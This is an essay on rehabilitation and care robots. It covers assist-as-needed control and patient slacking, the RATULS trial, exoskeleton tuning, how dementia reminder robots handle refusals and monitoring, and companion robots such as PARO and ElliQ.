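Therapists often try to give a patient the least help that will get a movement done. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, turned this principle into a rule for a robot, known as assist-as-needed control. They penalised the robot both for errors in the person's movement and for the force it applied, and worked out how it could keep the total penalty low. Slightly simplified, the answer is:

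next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The error is how far the movement misses its target, and g sets how strongly the robot reacts to a miss. The forgetting factor, f, is below 1, so assistance shrinks when there is no error. With f = 0.9, it falls to 90% of its starting level after one step, 81% after two and about 35% after ten. If the movement starts to go wrong, the second term adds help again.

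A patient who can't manage alone still gets help under this rule, but only while slightly off target. Suppose a man needs 10 newtons of support to keep his arm at the right height. With f = 0.9, the robot drops 1 newton at each step. If g is 1 newton per centimetre, his arm settles 1 centimetre too low, where the robot adds back 1 newton at each step to correct the error. With f = 0.4, the robot drops 6 newtons at each step, so his arm would settle 6 centimetres too low unless he lifted more of it himself.

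How fast the robot should reduce its assistance, or "forget", depends on the person. In Emken and colleagues' model, the nervous system follows a similar rule, increasing muscle force after an error and gradually reducing it when the movement goes well. They had found an average forgetting factor of 0.76 in unimpaired walkers. The table shows how much force remains after consecutive steps without error.

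| | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, f = 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| Person, f = 0.76 | 76% | 44% | 6% |
| Robot, f = 0.4 | 40% | 6% | almost none |

With f = 0.9, the person's effort fades faster than the robot's help, so the robot ends up carrying most of the load. The person keeps working only if the robot's help fades faster than their effort. The values that Emken and colleagues chose imply a forgetting factor of about 0.4 for the robot.

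The researchers tested this on ten unimpaired people walking on a treadmill. A robot pushed each person's left leg upward during the step, with a force of about 6% of body weight, to imitate an impairment. The robot also supplied the assistance, which cancelled part of the push. At the recommended setting, the assistance faded as people learned to resist the push, but it never reached zero, because the robot treated normal variation in their steps as error. When the researchers made it ignore that variation, the assistance faded out for everyone.

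Four of the ten also walked with f = 0.9. For them, the robot eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. When the push stopped without warning, they overcorrected much less than people who had faced its full force, which suggests they had learned little about resisting it.

Even well-tuned assistance can slow learning because it exposes people to a task's difficulty only gradually. Emken and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn faster when their errors are exaggerated, provided mistakes are safe. The case for assistance is strongest when a mistake could cause a fall or discourage the patient.

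### Slacking in stroke patients

*Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) gives clearer evidence that patients leave work to a robot. Eleven people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier wore a motorised frame on the weak arm and followed a target from side to side on a screen. The robot learned from their errors how much force each arm needed. Without a forgetting term, which reduces the force when errors are small, it ended up holding nearly the full weight of the arm, however mild the impairment. When the term was included, the robot's support matched the severity of the impairment and average errors stayed under 2 centimetres, so patients could do more than they had been doing.

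Researchers call this slacking, although the patients were following instructions. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes models in which the nervous system balances error against effort, so patients can slack without deciding to. Slacking is a problem for robots that learn what people want by watching them. If a man lets such a robot carry his arm, it would infer that he wants it carried, even though he may very much want to lift it himself.

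Wolbrecht and colleagues didn't test whether patients recover better when they slack less. They suggested comparing two groups who make the same movements, with the robot's forgetting rate set differently for each group. Engineers are still designing controllers to prevent slacking, as in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*, published in April 2026, but there is still little clinical evidence that this improves recovery.

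Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, looked for trials in which the groups differed only in the robot's physical assistance. They found 13, all small. One compared assist-as-needed control with constant guidance in 38 people. Another gave 30 people enough help to succeed either 82% or 55% of the time. Pooling nine trials, with 272 stroke survivors, showed a moderate benefit of 0.43 standard deviations for the experimental form of assistance, but the uncertainty ranged from no effect to a large one.

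That average can't show how much help is best, because some of the comparisons in it are between assistance and no assistance, while others are between different kinds or amounts of assistance. The reviewers also excluded trials if they judged that one group had to participate more actively than the other. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the robot's force, but it removes much of the evidence on whether the patient's effort matters.

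### The RATULS trial

The largest trial of a rehabilitation robot for the arm tested whether robot training improves arm function. In *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 770 people at four British centres to one of three groups. All had moderate or severe difficulty using an arm after a first stroke between a week and five years earlier. One group trained with the MIT-Manus robotic gym, which adjusts its help to the patient's ability. Another worked towards their own goals by practising everyday tasks with a therapist. Both groups trained for 45 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care. The third group had usual care only.

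The main outcome was success on the Action Research Arm Test, which scores gripping, pinching and other arm tasks from 0 to 57. Success meant gaining at least 3 to 6 points, depending on how much function people started with, and those with less function had a lower threshold.

| | Robot training | Practice with a therapist | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 3 months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
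| Success at 6 months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Self-rated daily activities at 3 months (0–100) | 50.8 | 55.9 | 50.8 |
| Average cost per person at 6 months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Robot training did improve arm movement by 2.8 points more than usual care on a 66-point scale, but clinicians usually look for a gain of 4 or 5. The improvement didn't carry over into daily life. At three months, the robot group rated their daily activities lower than the group who practised with a therapist, but that gap had mostly closed by six months.

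The robot adjusted its help, so slacking is not an obvious explanation. Rodgers and colleagues suggest that the robot's exercises may not have felt meaningful to patients. They didn't include gripping or pinching and trained only one arm, whereas everyday tasks like making a sandwich take two. Therapists built their sessions around such tasks. The programmes differed in too many other ways to tell whether the patients' personal goals helped, and practice with a therapist didn't clearly beat usual care on the main outcome either.

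The trial also had limits that could have hidden a benefit. About 68% of participants started with a score of 7 or less, and some probably had little chance of recovery. More people dropped out of usual care than out of the other groups, mostly early in the trial and because they were disappointed with the group they were assigned to.

Newer evidence is broadly consistent with RATULS. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke*, summarised 21 meta-analyses published since 2019 and concluded that robot therapy improves arm movement more than conventional therapy but has no significant advantage in daily activities. Some of the 21 had different results, including one that pooled 15 trials in which patients used robots to practise tasks, and also found gains in daily living. This fits the idea that patients benefit more from practising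 what they want to do, but doesn't prove it.

### Tuning an exoskeleton by energy or by preference

Engineers have faced a similar choice of goal with exoskeletons, motorised frames worn on the body. For years they mostly tuned walking exoskeletons to minimise the energy the wearer uses. Elliott Rouse, an engineer quoted in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023), calls this the field's gold standard but thinks it gets too much weight, because people barely notice changes in their metabolic rate. Wearers might still benefit from a saving they can't feel, perhaps by tiring later on a long walk.

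Kim Ingraham, Rouse and colleagues let people tune powered ankle exoskeletons themselves while walking on a treadmill, as described in the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). The wearers tapped points on a blank grid, without being told that one direction changed the strength of the assistance and the other changed its timing. First-time users settled on a favourite in about one minute and 45 seconds. Their height and weight, which experts often use for tuning, did not predict what they chose.

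During the experiment, first-time users came to prefer more assistance, and experienced users preferred much more than beginners did. Settings that suit someone on the first day may therefore soon need changing. In rehabilitation, a growing preference for assistance would be harder to interpret, because the wearer might be learning to use the device well or to let it do the work.

Newer studies have checked whether the settings people like also save energy. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 healthy beginners adjust four timings on a hip exoskeleton. This took them 11 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time an earlier energy-based method needed for two settings. The settings they chose varied widely, and reduced the energy cost of walking by 16.6% compared with wearing the device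 unpowered. The researchers estimate a saving of about 13% compared with not wearing it.

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also tuned a leg exoskeleton to its wearers' preferences, and measured energy savings of 8.6% to 13.0% on three tasks compared with wearing no exoskeleton. Preferred settings can therefore save energy, but they aren't necessarily the most efficient. Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a hip exoskeleton of similar strength could save 20% to 25%. They also found that shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride didn't significantly change energy use, so wearers may have been choosing by feel among equally efficient settings. When asked in a questionnaire how much they controlled their own movements, wearers scored 0.80 out of 1 with the motors idle and 0.49 with the assistance they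 had chosen.

People may also prefer a level of assistance that isn't the most comfortable. In *Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* (2025), low assistance caused the least discomfort at every weight people handled, but they tended to prefer high assistance for heavy weights. They seem to have accepted some discomfort in exchange for more help.

These results transfer poorly to rehabilitation. Schäfer and colleagues fixed the strength of the assistance, so their wearers couldn't ask for more help, the choice that matters most for slacking. Saving energy also isn't always good in therapy. Wolbrecht and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking with a stiff robot than with help from therapists. That would be a success for someone who wants to walk to the shops, but when a patient is relearning to walk, it may mean that the robot is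 doing the exercise.

### An agreed goal and a request for help

Suppose a man has agreed with his therapist to work on lifting a cup, and halfway through a session he asks the robot to do more of the lifting. In an assistance game, the discount factor would determine how the robot weighs his discomfort now against his recovery later. Say that one more hard repetition causes him 1 point of discomfort today and brings 1.5 points of better arm use in 90 days. With a discount factor of 0.999 a day, the later benefit is worth 1.37 points today, so the robot should not take over more of the lifting. With a factor of 0.99, the benefit is worth only 0.61 points, so the robot should do as he asks.

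The robot can't safely infer this number from what he does during the exercise, because a tired person may act as though he hardly cares about the future. This is the main argument for following the agreed goal. He agreed to it when he was rested and could ask the therapist what the effort was for, but he makes his request when the effort feels worst and the benefit is months away. If he also slacks without noticing, his behaviour is an even poorer guide to what he wants than his words.

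However, the request may reflect something nobody knew when they set the goal, such as new pain in his shoulder or a bad night's sleep. It is also his body, and agreeing to an exercise last week doesn't give a machine permission to ignore him today. The evidence that extra effort brings a later benefit is uncertain too. If there were only a 50% chance that it would, the later benefit in the example would be worth about 0.69 even at the higher discount factor, and the robot should help. Patients may also stop attending if they dread an exercise, although RATULS participants attended a median of 35 of their 36 robot sessions.

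If he says "stop", the robot should stop, whatever he agreed to. If he asks for more help, the robot can provide it and then gradually reduce it. With f = 0.4, an extra 5 newtons would fall to 2 on the next repetition and 0.8 on the one after, as long as his arm stayed on target. If he asks for more help in every session, the exercise is probably too hard or the goal is wrong, and he and the therapist should discuss it.

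A therapist can usually judge better than the patient how much difficulty a weak arm can take, but the patient knows what he wants to use the arm for. *Evaluation of the enhanced upper limb therapy programme* describes how the therapist-led sessions in RATULS built repeated practice around personal goals, which lets both contribute what they know. Some patients may decide that they would rather learn to manage with one hand than spend months on a small improvement in the other, and a robot that scores only how accurately the arm moves would treat that decision as a lack of effort.

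An agreement made in advance also carries less weight if the patient can no longer remember or understand it, as can happen with dementia. The robot would then be holding him to a goal that, as far as he knows, someone else chose.

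## Reminder robots in dementia care, and the right to refuse

A man with dementia may not remember agreeing to exercise, but a robot can at least ask him again when the time comes. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a robot in Durham, New Hampshire, that asked Brian Marquis, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." Marquis, who is 59, has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. He said yes, and the robot's screen played an exercise video.

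A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire is trying out a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that sells for nearly $30,000, in the home of Marquis and his wife, Brenda. The couple call it Robbie. It reminds Marquis to eat lunch, drink water, take his medicine and follow an evening routine. It prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. The full list of prompts hangs on their wall.

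Brenda Marquis has disabilities of her own and uses a motorised wheelchair. She could not find enough home care workers, so she wrote to a professor at the university for advice about robotic dogs. The robot, Robbie, now helps them both. He says it "set me free almost", because he can't remember to wash by himself, and she can go shopping or play mahjong without worrying about him. These two benefits can conflict. If he says no to lunch and the robot accepts it, he gets his way, but she may no longer feel able to go out.

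### How the New Hampshire robot works

*An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots* (Gu, Begum and colleagues, 2020) described an early version of the system with two protocols. In the first, the robot finds the person, reminds him to take his medicine, and phones the caregiver if he doesn't respond. The second is meant to stop him wandering off at an unusual time, such as after 9 p.m. The robot asks him to stay in, then shows a recorded video of his caregiver asking the same thing, and finally calls the caregiver and an emergency contact such as the police.

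The planner for the medicine protocol has a single goal, that the person is safe, and this goal does not include what he wants. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots* describes a later plan in which the robot makes a few attempts and then alerts a remote caregiver if the patient still hasn't taken the medicine. Someone who has decided against the pill would therefore set off the same alert as someone who slept through the reminders.

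Eight relatives of people with dementia watched students act out both protocols, then filled in a questionnaire, and the software used their answers to change the robot's plans. They commonly wanted the robot to help find a missing medicine bottle, and to call the police only if it couldn't reach the caregiver. Seven of the eight expected the robot to support them as caregivers, and six expected to be comfortable with it. The people with dementia had no part in the redesign, even though the robot would stop them at the door.

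The university has since moved the robot into homes. Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, reported on a pilot with five families, each taking part for about six months. Some prompts depend on the time, and others on where the person is or what they are doing. One man got a reminder to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). Another family needed an alert if the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, tried to get out of bed at night. One participant was at first interested in a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for walks, but came to find it intrusive because he knew he could manage this himself.

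Downs (2026), in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, studied two pairs of caregiver and care recipient who had the robot at home for at least three months. If a care recipient stood at the microwave long enough to suggest confusion, the robot came over and played a video on how to use the microwave. The caregivers felt less burdened, and Downs reports that the care recipients became more independent. The study measured success by progress towards the care team's goals, one of which was wearing suitable footwear on walks. A robot could score well on that goal by giving a reminder that the care recipient would rather not hear.

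*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (University of New Hampshire, 2026) reports positive feedback from tests in two households. That is too few to show how the robot would do elsewhere, and the university plans a larger randomised trial. The same source describes the robot as ensuring that people comply with its prompts, which fits poorly with asking them a question they can answer with no.

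### Scoring a refused dose

It makes sense to give more help to someone who has forgotten their medicine or can't work out what to do with it. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a medicine robot that adapts its assistance to the person in this way. But someone who has decided not to take a pill doesn't need a clearer explanation of how to take it. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, designed a reminder robot that has to decide what to do when someone refuses.

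They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to weigh three duties: helping the patient benefit from the medicine, preventing harm from a missed dose, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Any of these duties can be outweighed by the others. The Andersons explain in Scientific American that an ethical principle determines how often the robot reminds the patient. According to AZoRobotics, the robot backs off if missing a dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller. If the risk is serious, it can inform a doctor or another caregiver.

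The method starts by scoring the robot's possible actions. In one of the Andersons' tables, an ordinary reminder scores 0 for respect for autonomy, a warning scores −1, and notifying someone scores −2. In *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent*, Anderson, Anderson and Anderson describe how a program can establish such scores through an automated dialogue with an ethicist. The dialogue identifies which features of an action matter ethically, how strong each can be, and whether the robot has a duty to increase or reduce it. The program then derives a general rule from the ethicist's judgements on particular cases.

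In a simplified example, the robot must either accept a refusal or call a clinician, and an ethicist judges three cases. Each number is the score for calling minus the score for accepting.

| Refused medicine | Harm prevented | Benefit gained | Respect for autonomy | Ethicist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller for a mild ache | 0 | 1 | −2 | Accept |
| Heart medicine, several hours late | 2 | 1 | −2 | Call |
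| Antibiotic, a little late | 1 | 1 | −2 | Accept |

From the first two cases, the program can infer that harm made the difference, because the other scores are the same. It can't yet infer whether the robot should call once the harm score reaches 1 or only at 2. The antibiotic case sets the threshold for calling at 2. Suppose the program has also learned from other cases to repeat a reminder, which intrudes less than a call, once the score reaches 1.

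A woman refuses her heart medicine at 8 a.m. Her doctor has told the system that the harm from missing it rises steadily from 0 to 2 over four hours. The robot accepts her refusal, and it never forces her to take anything. At 10 a.m. the harm score reaches 1, so the robot reminds her again, and she refuses again. At noon the score reaches 2 and the robot calls a clinician.

The outcome depends as much on the doctor's estimates as on the rule the ethicist helped produce. If the doctor had entered eight hours instead of four, the second reminder would come at noon and the call at 4 p.m. If the doctor had put the greatest possible harm at 1.5, the robot would never call.

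The main objection to this approach is that someone who scores a missed dose at 2 and a phone call at −2 has already made the difficult judgement, and the program only does arithmetic with it. The same −2 applies to a woman who hardly minds a call to her doctor and to another who left hospital to get away from that kind of supervision. The scores also leave out a person's reasons for refusing. She may have taken the pill already, or it may make her dizzy, in which case her refusal is useful medical information.

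The Andersons' defenders can reply that caregivers already make these judgements, usually without stating them and perhaps differently from day to day. If the scores are written down, a family can read them, dispute them and have them changed. Judging whole cases is also easier than deciding in the abstract how much harm is worth how much autonomy. Anderson and colleagues add that the human designers, not the robot, are responsible for what it does, so someone is accountable for the scores.

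The reply gives good reasons for writing the rule down, but weaker ones for leaving it to an ethicist. The patient knows best how much a second reminder or a call to her doctor would bother her, and she could score both herself when the robot arrives. Her doctor could still estimate the medical harm.

### Autonomy, safety and being watched

The ethicists Sorell and Draper would give her wishes more weight than a score of −2 does. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* summarises their framework for robots in older people's homes, which has six values: autonomy, safety, enablement (helping people regain abilities), independence, privacy and social connectedness. They argued that autonomy should come first when these values conflict. They were considering a mentally able person living alone with Care-O-bot 3, the robot that served drinks in the German care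 home, so their ranking does not directly apply to someone with dementia.

Draper and Sorell then tested the framework on 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, or paid carers, and discussed four invented disputes. In one, Louis, a 75-year-old man, falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he once lay on the floor for hours. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he doesn't.

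The groups generally put autonomy first but made an exception for serious harm. In every group, the prevailing view was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis had told it not to. Most favoured giving him time to get up first, and one paid carer suggested ten minutes. Louis could also choose whom the robot called, but he could not switch the alert off completely. Paid carers were less willing than the others to let the older person make the final decision, partly because they must divide their time among many clients.

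In another case, a woman with leg ulcers ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window. Participants did not object to reminders about medicine, but they worried that a robot could keep asking indefinitely. A human carer can sense when to stop, or offer to wait until her television programme is over. A robot that keeps asking until she gives in has coerced her, even if its suggestions were always polite. Participants therefore wanted a limit on how long it could press her.

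Some participants thought that people should stick to whatever they had agreed when the robot arrived. Draper and Sorell built on this by proposing that, before accepting a robot, a person should learn what it can do, help choose which functions would be useful, and find out how to refuse or withdraw cooperation later. A trial period would let her decide from experience whether to accept it. The man in New Hampshire, for example, could only find out that the shoe reminder annoyed him by living with it.

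To remind people only when they need it, a robot has to monitor them. One that works like an alarm clock needs no personal information, but the user may come to rely on it instead of her memory, or take a second dose when it goes off after she has already taken the first. A robot that checks whether she has taken the pill can stay silent when she remembers, but it then holds a record of every missed dose, which her doctor could use to check whether she is telling the truth about taking her pills. Draper and Sorell argue that the doctor should need her consent to see this record, since patients without such a robot can keep missed doses to themselves. They would still allow an alert if the missed doses became dangerous.

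Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on the ethics of robots, were concerned in 2012 that monitoring would take away older people's privacy, and that robots built to keep them from danger could end up restraining them. The New Hampshire protocol for wandering comes close to such restraint. The robot can send the police after a man who leaves, though it doesn't block the door. Sending the police may be right for someone who gets lost in the dark. But a man who has always taken a walk at ten at night would in effect be under a curfew unless his caregiver changed the setting.

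Caregivers and clinicians can disagree about monitoring. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes an earlier study of an older person who needs fall detection in the bathroom but wants privacy there. Medical staff wanted the filming to stop as soon as the person asked, while caregivers saw watching as part of their duty. The researchers responded with software that analyses the person's joint movements instead of storing camera footage. This prevents anyone from watching the footage later, though some people may still object to having a camera in the bathroom.

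### What residents want and what staff want

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* is mainly about a robot that would remind nursing-home residents about therapy and take them there. The researchers spoke to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants picked the three most important values for each of the robot's tasks from 14 cards. The researchers found eight more values in what people said, making 22 in all.

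People mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. They mentioned autonomy much less, probably because it came up mainly when they discussed a resident refusing to go, whereas safety mattered throughout the journey. Counting mentions is therefore a poor way to rank values. The disagreements between groups are more useful to a designer:

| Question | Residents | Staff and relatives |
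|---|---|---|
| What if a resident refuses therapy? | Respect the decision | Try to motivate the resident before accepting it |
| Who should hear about a refusal? | Not a concern they raised | Therapists want the robot to tell them |
| Are talks with the robot private? | One resident's trust depends on it | Caregivers want to know about physical and mental health |
| What does respect mean? | Recognising residents' right to decide | Two relatives want politeness with some authority |

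Residents also differed among themselves, so a single rule for the whole home would not suit everyone. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another said it should never enter without permission.

The therapists said they always try to motivate a resident at least twice, and that even they find it difficult to judge whether a few more sentences will help. They want to know about refusals so that they can step in, and they see this as ordinary teamwork. In the Andersons' table, by contrast, notifying someone is the action that reduces autonomy the most. Both views make sense, because a therapist who hears about a refusal may come and ask what is wrong, but the resident may feel that the robot has reported her.

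The risk is greater with conversations. A resident who believes her conversations with the robot are private may tell it that she feels low or has stopped eating, which caregivers would want to know. The researchers warn that passing on such information without consent could make residents feel that staff are watching them through the robot. It would be fairer for the robot to tell residents in advance what it will pass on, even if some then tell it less.

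These findings come from only five residents, and a member of the care staff sat in on their group discussion. People who depend on staff for their daily care may be reluctant to criticise that care when staff are present.

### Refusals on good days and bad days

Many of the focus-group participants accepted that a person's choices might count for less as their mental abilities declined, especially if safety was at stake. But the decline is seldom steady, and a person may understand a decision in the morning but not in the evening. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (2021), a paper on the risks of personalising robots for dementia care, describes dementia as progressive and unpredictable, and notes that people's needs and preferences change with it.

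For a robot, this means that the timing of a second reminder matters. Suppose a woman's family think it 80% likely that, when thinking clearly, she wants her medicine. She is clear-headed 70% of the time, and then she accepts the pill if she wants it and refuses it if she doesn't. When confused, she refuses half the time whatever she wants. The probability of a refusal is therefore 0.15 if she wants the medicine and 0.85 if she doesn't. After one refusal, the probability that she really doesn't want it rises from 0.2 to:

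(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.59

If she refuses again the next morning, it rises to 0.89. Asking again after five minutes reveals much less, because if she was confused the first time she probably still is. When the medicine can wait, a robot should therefore space its reminders well apart, which also makes them less like nagging.

A calculation like this can help a caregiver interpret a refusal, but it would be a mistake to let the robot use it to decide whether the refusal counts. Even a confused person may have a good reason to refuse, such as a tablet that is hard to swallow. Someone who knows her can find that out by talking to her.

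The problem is harder when a lasting change leaves a person wanting something different from what she used to want. For example, soon after her diagnosis, a woman might ask her daughter to set the robot to keep reminding her about her medicine, whatever she says later, because she wants to stay in her own home as long as possible. Three years later, the reminders might upset her every morning, and she might no longer remember why she asked for them.

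The case for following her earlier wish is that she understood what was at stake when she made it, and it came from what she cared about over a long life. If later refusals always cancelled such requests, nobody could plan for their own dementia. On the other hand, she is the one who is distressed now, and when she gave the instruction she couldn't know how it would feel. Her earlier self also can't reconsider the plan in light of what has happened since, as people normally do.

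Her earlier wish is a good reason to keep looking for a way that works. The daughter could give her the pill herself, move it to a calmer time of day, or ask the doctor whether her mother still needs all of the medicines. The wish is a much weaker reason to let a machine upset her every morning, particularly if the medicine helps only a little.

Earlier refusals can also go out of date. The man who rejected the shoe reminder was right that he didn't need it. If he starts going out in the snow in slippers, his wife shouldn't have to treat his old answer as final. She could ask him again, or try the reminder for a week and see how he takes it.

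### When two people instruct the same robot

Most research on personalising robots deals with a single user, as Civit (2026) points out in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. In care, a robot may have to consider both a caregiver who knows how a task should go and a care recipient who experiences the result.

The simplest way to combine their wishes is a weighted average. Suppose a resident and her caregiver rate two options from 0 to 10. The resident gives "remind now" 2 and "remind later" 8, while the caregiver gives them 9 and 6. If w is the caregiver's share of the weight, the options score:

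remind now = 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

remind later = 8(1 − w) + 6w = 8 − 2w

With equal weights, "later" scores 7 and "now" scores 5.5. The resident prefers "later" by 6 points and the caregiver prefers "now" by only 3, so the robot reminds the resident now only if the caregiver's weight, w, is more than two-thirds, or more than twice the resident's.

This seems fair if both people use the scale the same way. With equal weights, a caregiver who exaggerated and answered 10 and 0 would win by 6 to 4. An honest caregiver would also win, by 6.5 to 6, if the resident didn't like to make a fuss and answered 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 8. Residents who are used to fitting in with staff routines may well answer like this.

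Another rule is to choose the option whose lowest rating is highest. Here that option is "later", which nobody rates below 6, while the resident rates "now" 2. This rule protects people from outcomes they strongly dislike, but anyone who rates an option 0 can usually block it.

Any average of the caregiver's and the resident's preferences suits some decisions better than others. A robot can reasonably compromise on the time of a reminder, because the caregiver has a shift to finish and the resident has breakfast to eat. It shouldn't compromise on whether the resident takes the pill. If she refuses, the robot shouldn't treat that as consent, even if it gives the caregiver's preferences a high weight.

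Civit objects that methods like these reduce wishes to numbers and lose the reasons behind them. The proposed alternative, gradual argumentation, treats each person's wishes and reasons, and the robot's observations, as arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument starts with a base score, and a formula combines the arguments into a final strength for each option.

Suppose "remind now" starts with a score of 0.5, and the robot speaks only if the final score is above 0.5. The caregiver's reason, that the resident tends to forget later on, supports reminding her now with a strength of 0.6. The resident's reason, that she is in the middle of breakfast, attacks it with a strength of 0.8. One simple formula multiplies the difference between these strengths by the starting score's distance from 1 if the support is stronger, or from 0 if the attack is stronger, and moves the score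 that far in that direction. Here the attack is stronger by 0.2, so the score falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.4, and the robot waits. Once the robot sees that breakfast is over, the resident's reason no longer counts. The caregiver's reason then raises the score from 0.5 by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, to 0.8, and the robot gives the reminder.

Ratings alone would have left out that the resident's 8 for "later" applied only until she finished eating. The method can also take in new arguments without retraining. Civit and colleagues have tried it in one case, a robot that assesses frailty in older adults, where a caregiver might want more exercise and a patient less. They have also developed a way to turn one person's ranking of arguments into base scores. But that doesn't establish how the caregiver's 0.6 compares with the resident's 0.8, so someone still has to choose the weights.

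Civit also wants people to be able to challenge the robot's decisions by giving new reasons or correcting the importance it assigns to a reason. This should work well for caregivers, who can usually explain what they want. A resident with dementia may know that she doesn't want the pill but be unable to say why. Unless a plain "no" carries a high score of its own, people who can argue better will usually overrule her.

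## Companion robots for older people, and the charge of deception

The main purpose of companion robots is to provide company or comfort, so they require less of people than reminder robots do. A resident who says no to a reminder robot is usually refusing to take a pill or go for a walk. But comfort is harder to measure than whether someone took a pill, so a companion robot can look successful without making anyone less lonely. Some critics also argue that the comfort depends on deception.

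### A robot seal, switched on and switched off

PARO is a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal and about as heavy as a newborn baby. It senses touch and sound. It can't crawl, but it moves its flippers and head, blinks, and makes noises like a real seal's. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* how it learns the names and kind words people give it and becomes more affectionate with use. It also repeats actions that got a good reaction, so in effect its goal is to be liked.

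The largest trial of PARO, reported by Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, studied 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Residents in one group of homes were given PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. A second group followed the same schedule using a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and the rest received usual care. A researcher handed over the seal, left the resident alone with it, and returned to collect it. Most earlier studies had used a helper to encourage people, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the helper had done them good.

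Researchers filmed the residents and timed how long they showed each emotion or behaviour. The table gives the differences after ten weeks in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.6 is medium by the trial's criteria.

| | PARO against switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not compared | Not compared |
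| Talking | More (0.29) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | Less (0.18) | Less (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

PARO held people's attention better than the switched-off seal and gave them more pleasure in the first week, but over the ten weeks it did not clearly make them happier or calmer. Its advantage in pleasure over usual care fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10 as the novelty wore off, and was gone five weeks after the sessions ended.

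Anger also rose slightly in the early weeks among residents who had PARO. In the videos, a few people accounted for most of it. They were angry because the seal had interrupted something, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when money is short, and that PARO should not replace time with staff.

The staff ratings are weak evidence either way, because many staff didn't complete the questionnaire. The trial also compared many outcomes at several times, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

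Newer evidence hasn't settled whether PARO helps. Inoue and colleagues compared one and three hours a week with PARO among 85 people with dementia in Japanese group homes. After a month, staff in the three-hour group reported a larger fall in the burden of caring. Residents' symptoms also improved more in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without a robot, and it stopped early because of COVID-19, with far fewer people than planned. PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, is a co-author. Among seven robot studies in the 2026 review *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions*, two found that quality of life improved significantly for people with dementia, while in another trial it declined significantly in the PARO group.

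### How ElliQ starts a conversation

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, sits on a table and looks something like a lamp. It has no face, but its upper part lights up and turns towards the person it is talking to. A screen beside it shows games, exercise videos and video calls.

Most voice assistants wait for a command, whereas ElliQ speaks first. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), co-written by company staff, outlines how this works. A camera and microphone detect what is going on in the room. To decide whether to speak and what to suggest, the software combines this with the time of day, the mood of what the user says, their responses to earlier suggestions, and a profile of their interests and habits. ElliQ might ask how someone slept, remind them to drink water, or offer a virtual trip to a museum.

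ElliQ starts conversations several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found ElliQ's prompts intrusive, patronising or a threat to their independence. The robot speaks first because a lonely person may not think to start a conversation with a machine. But this means that its software, rather than the user, determines when many of the conversations begin.

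### What New York's 95% means

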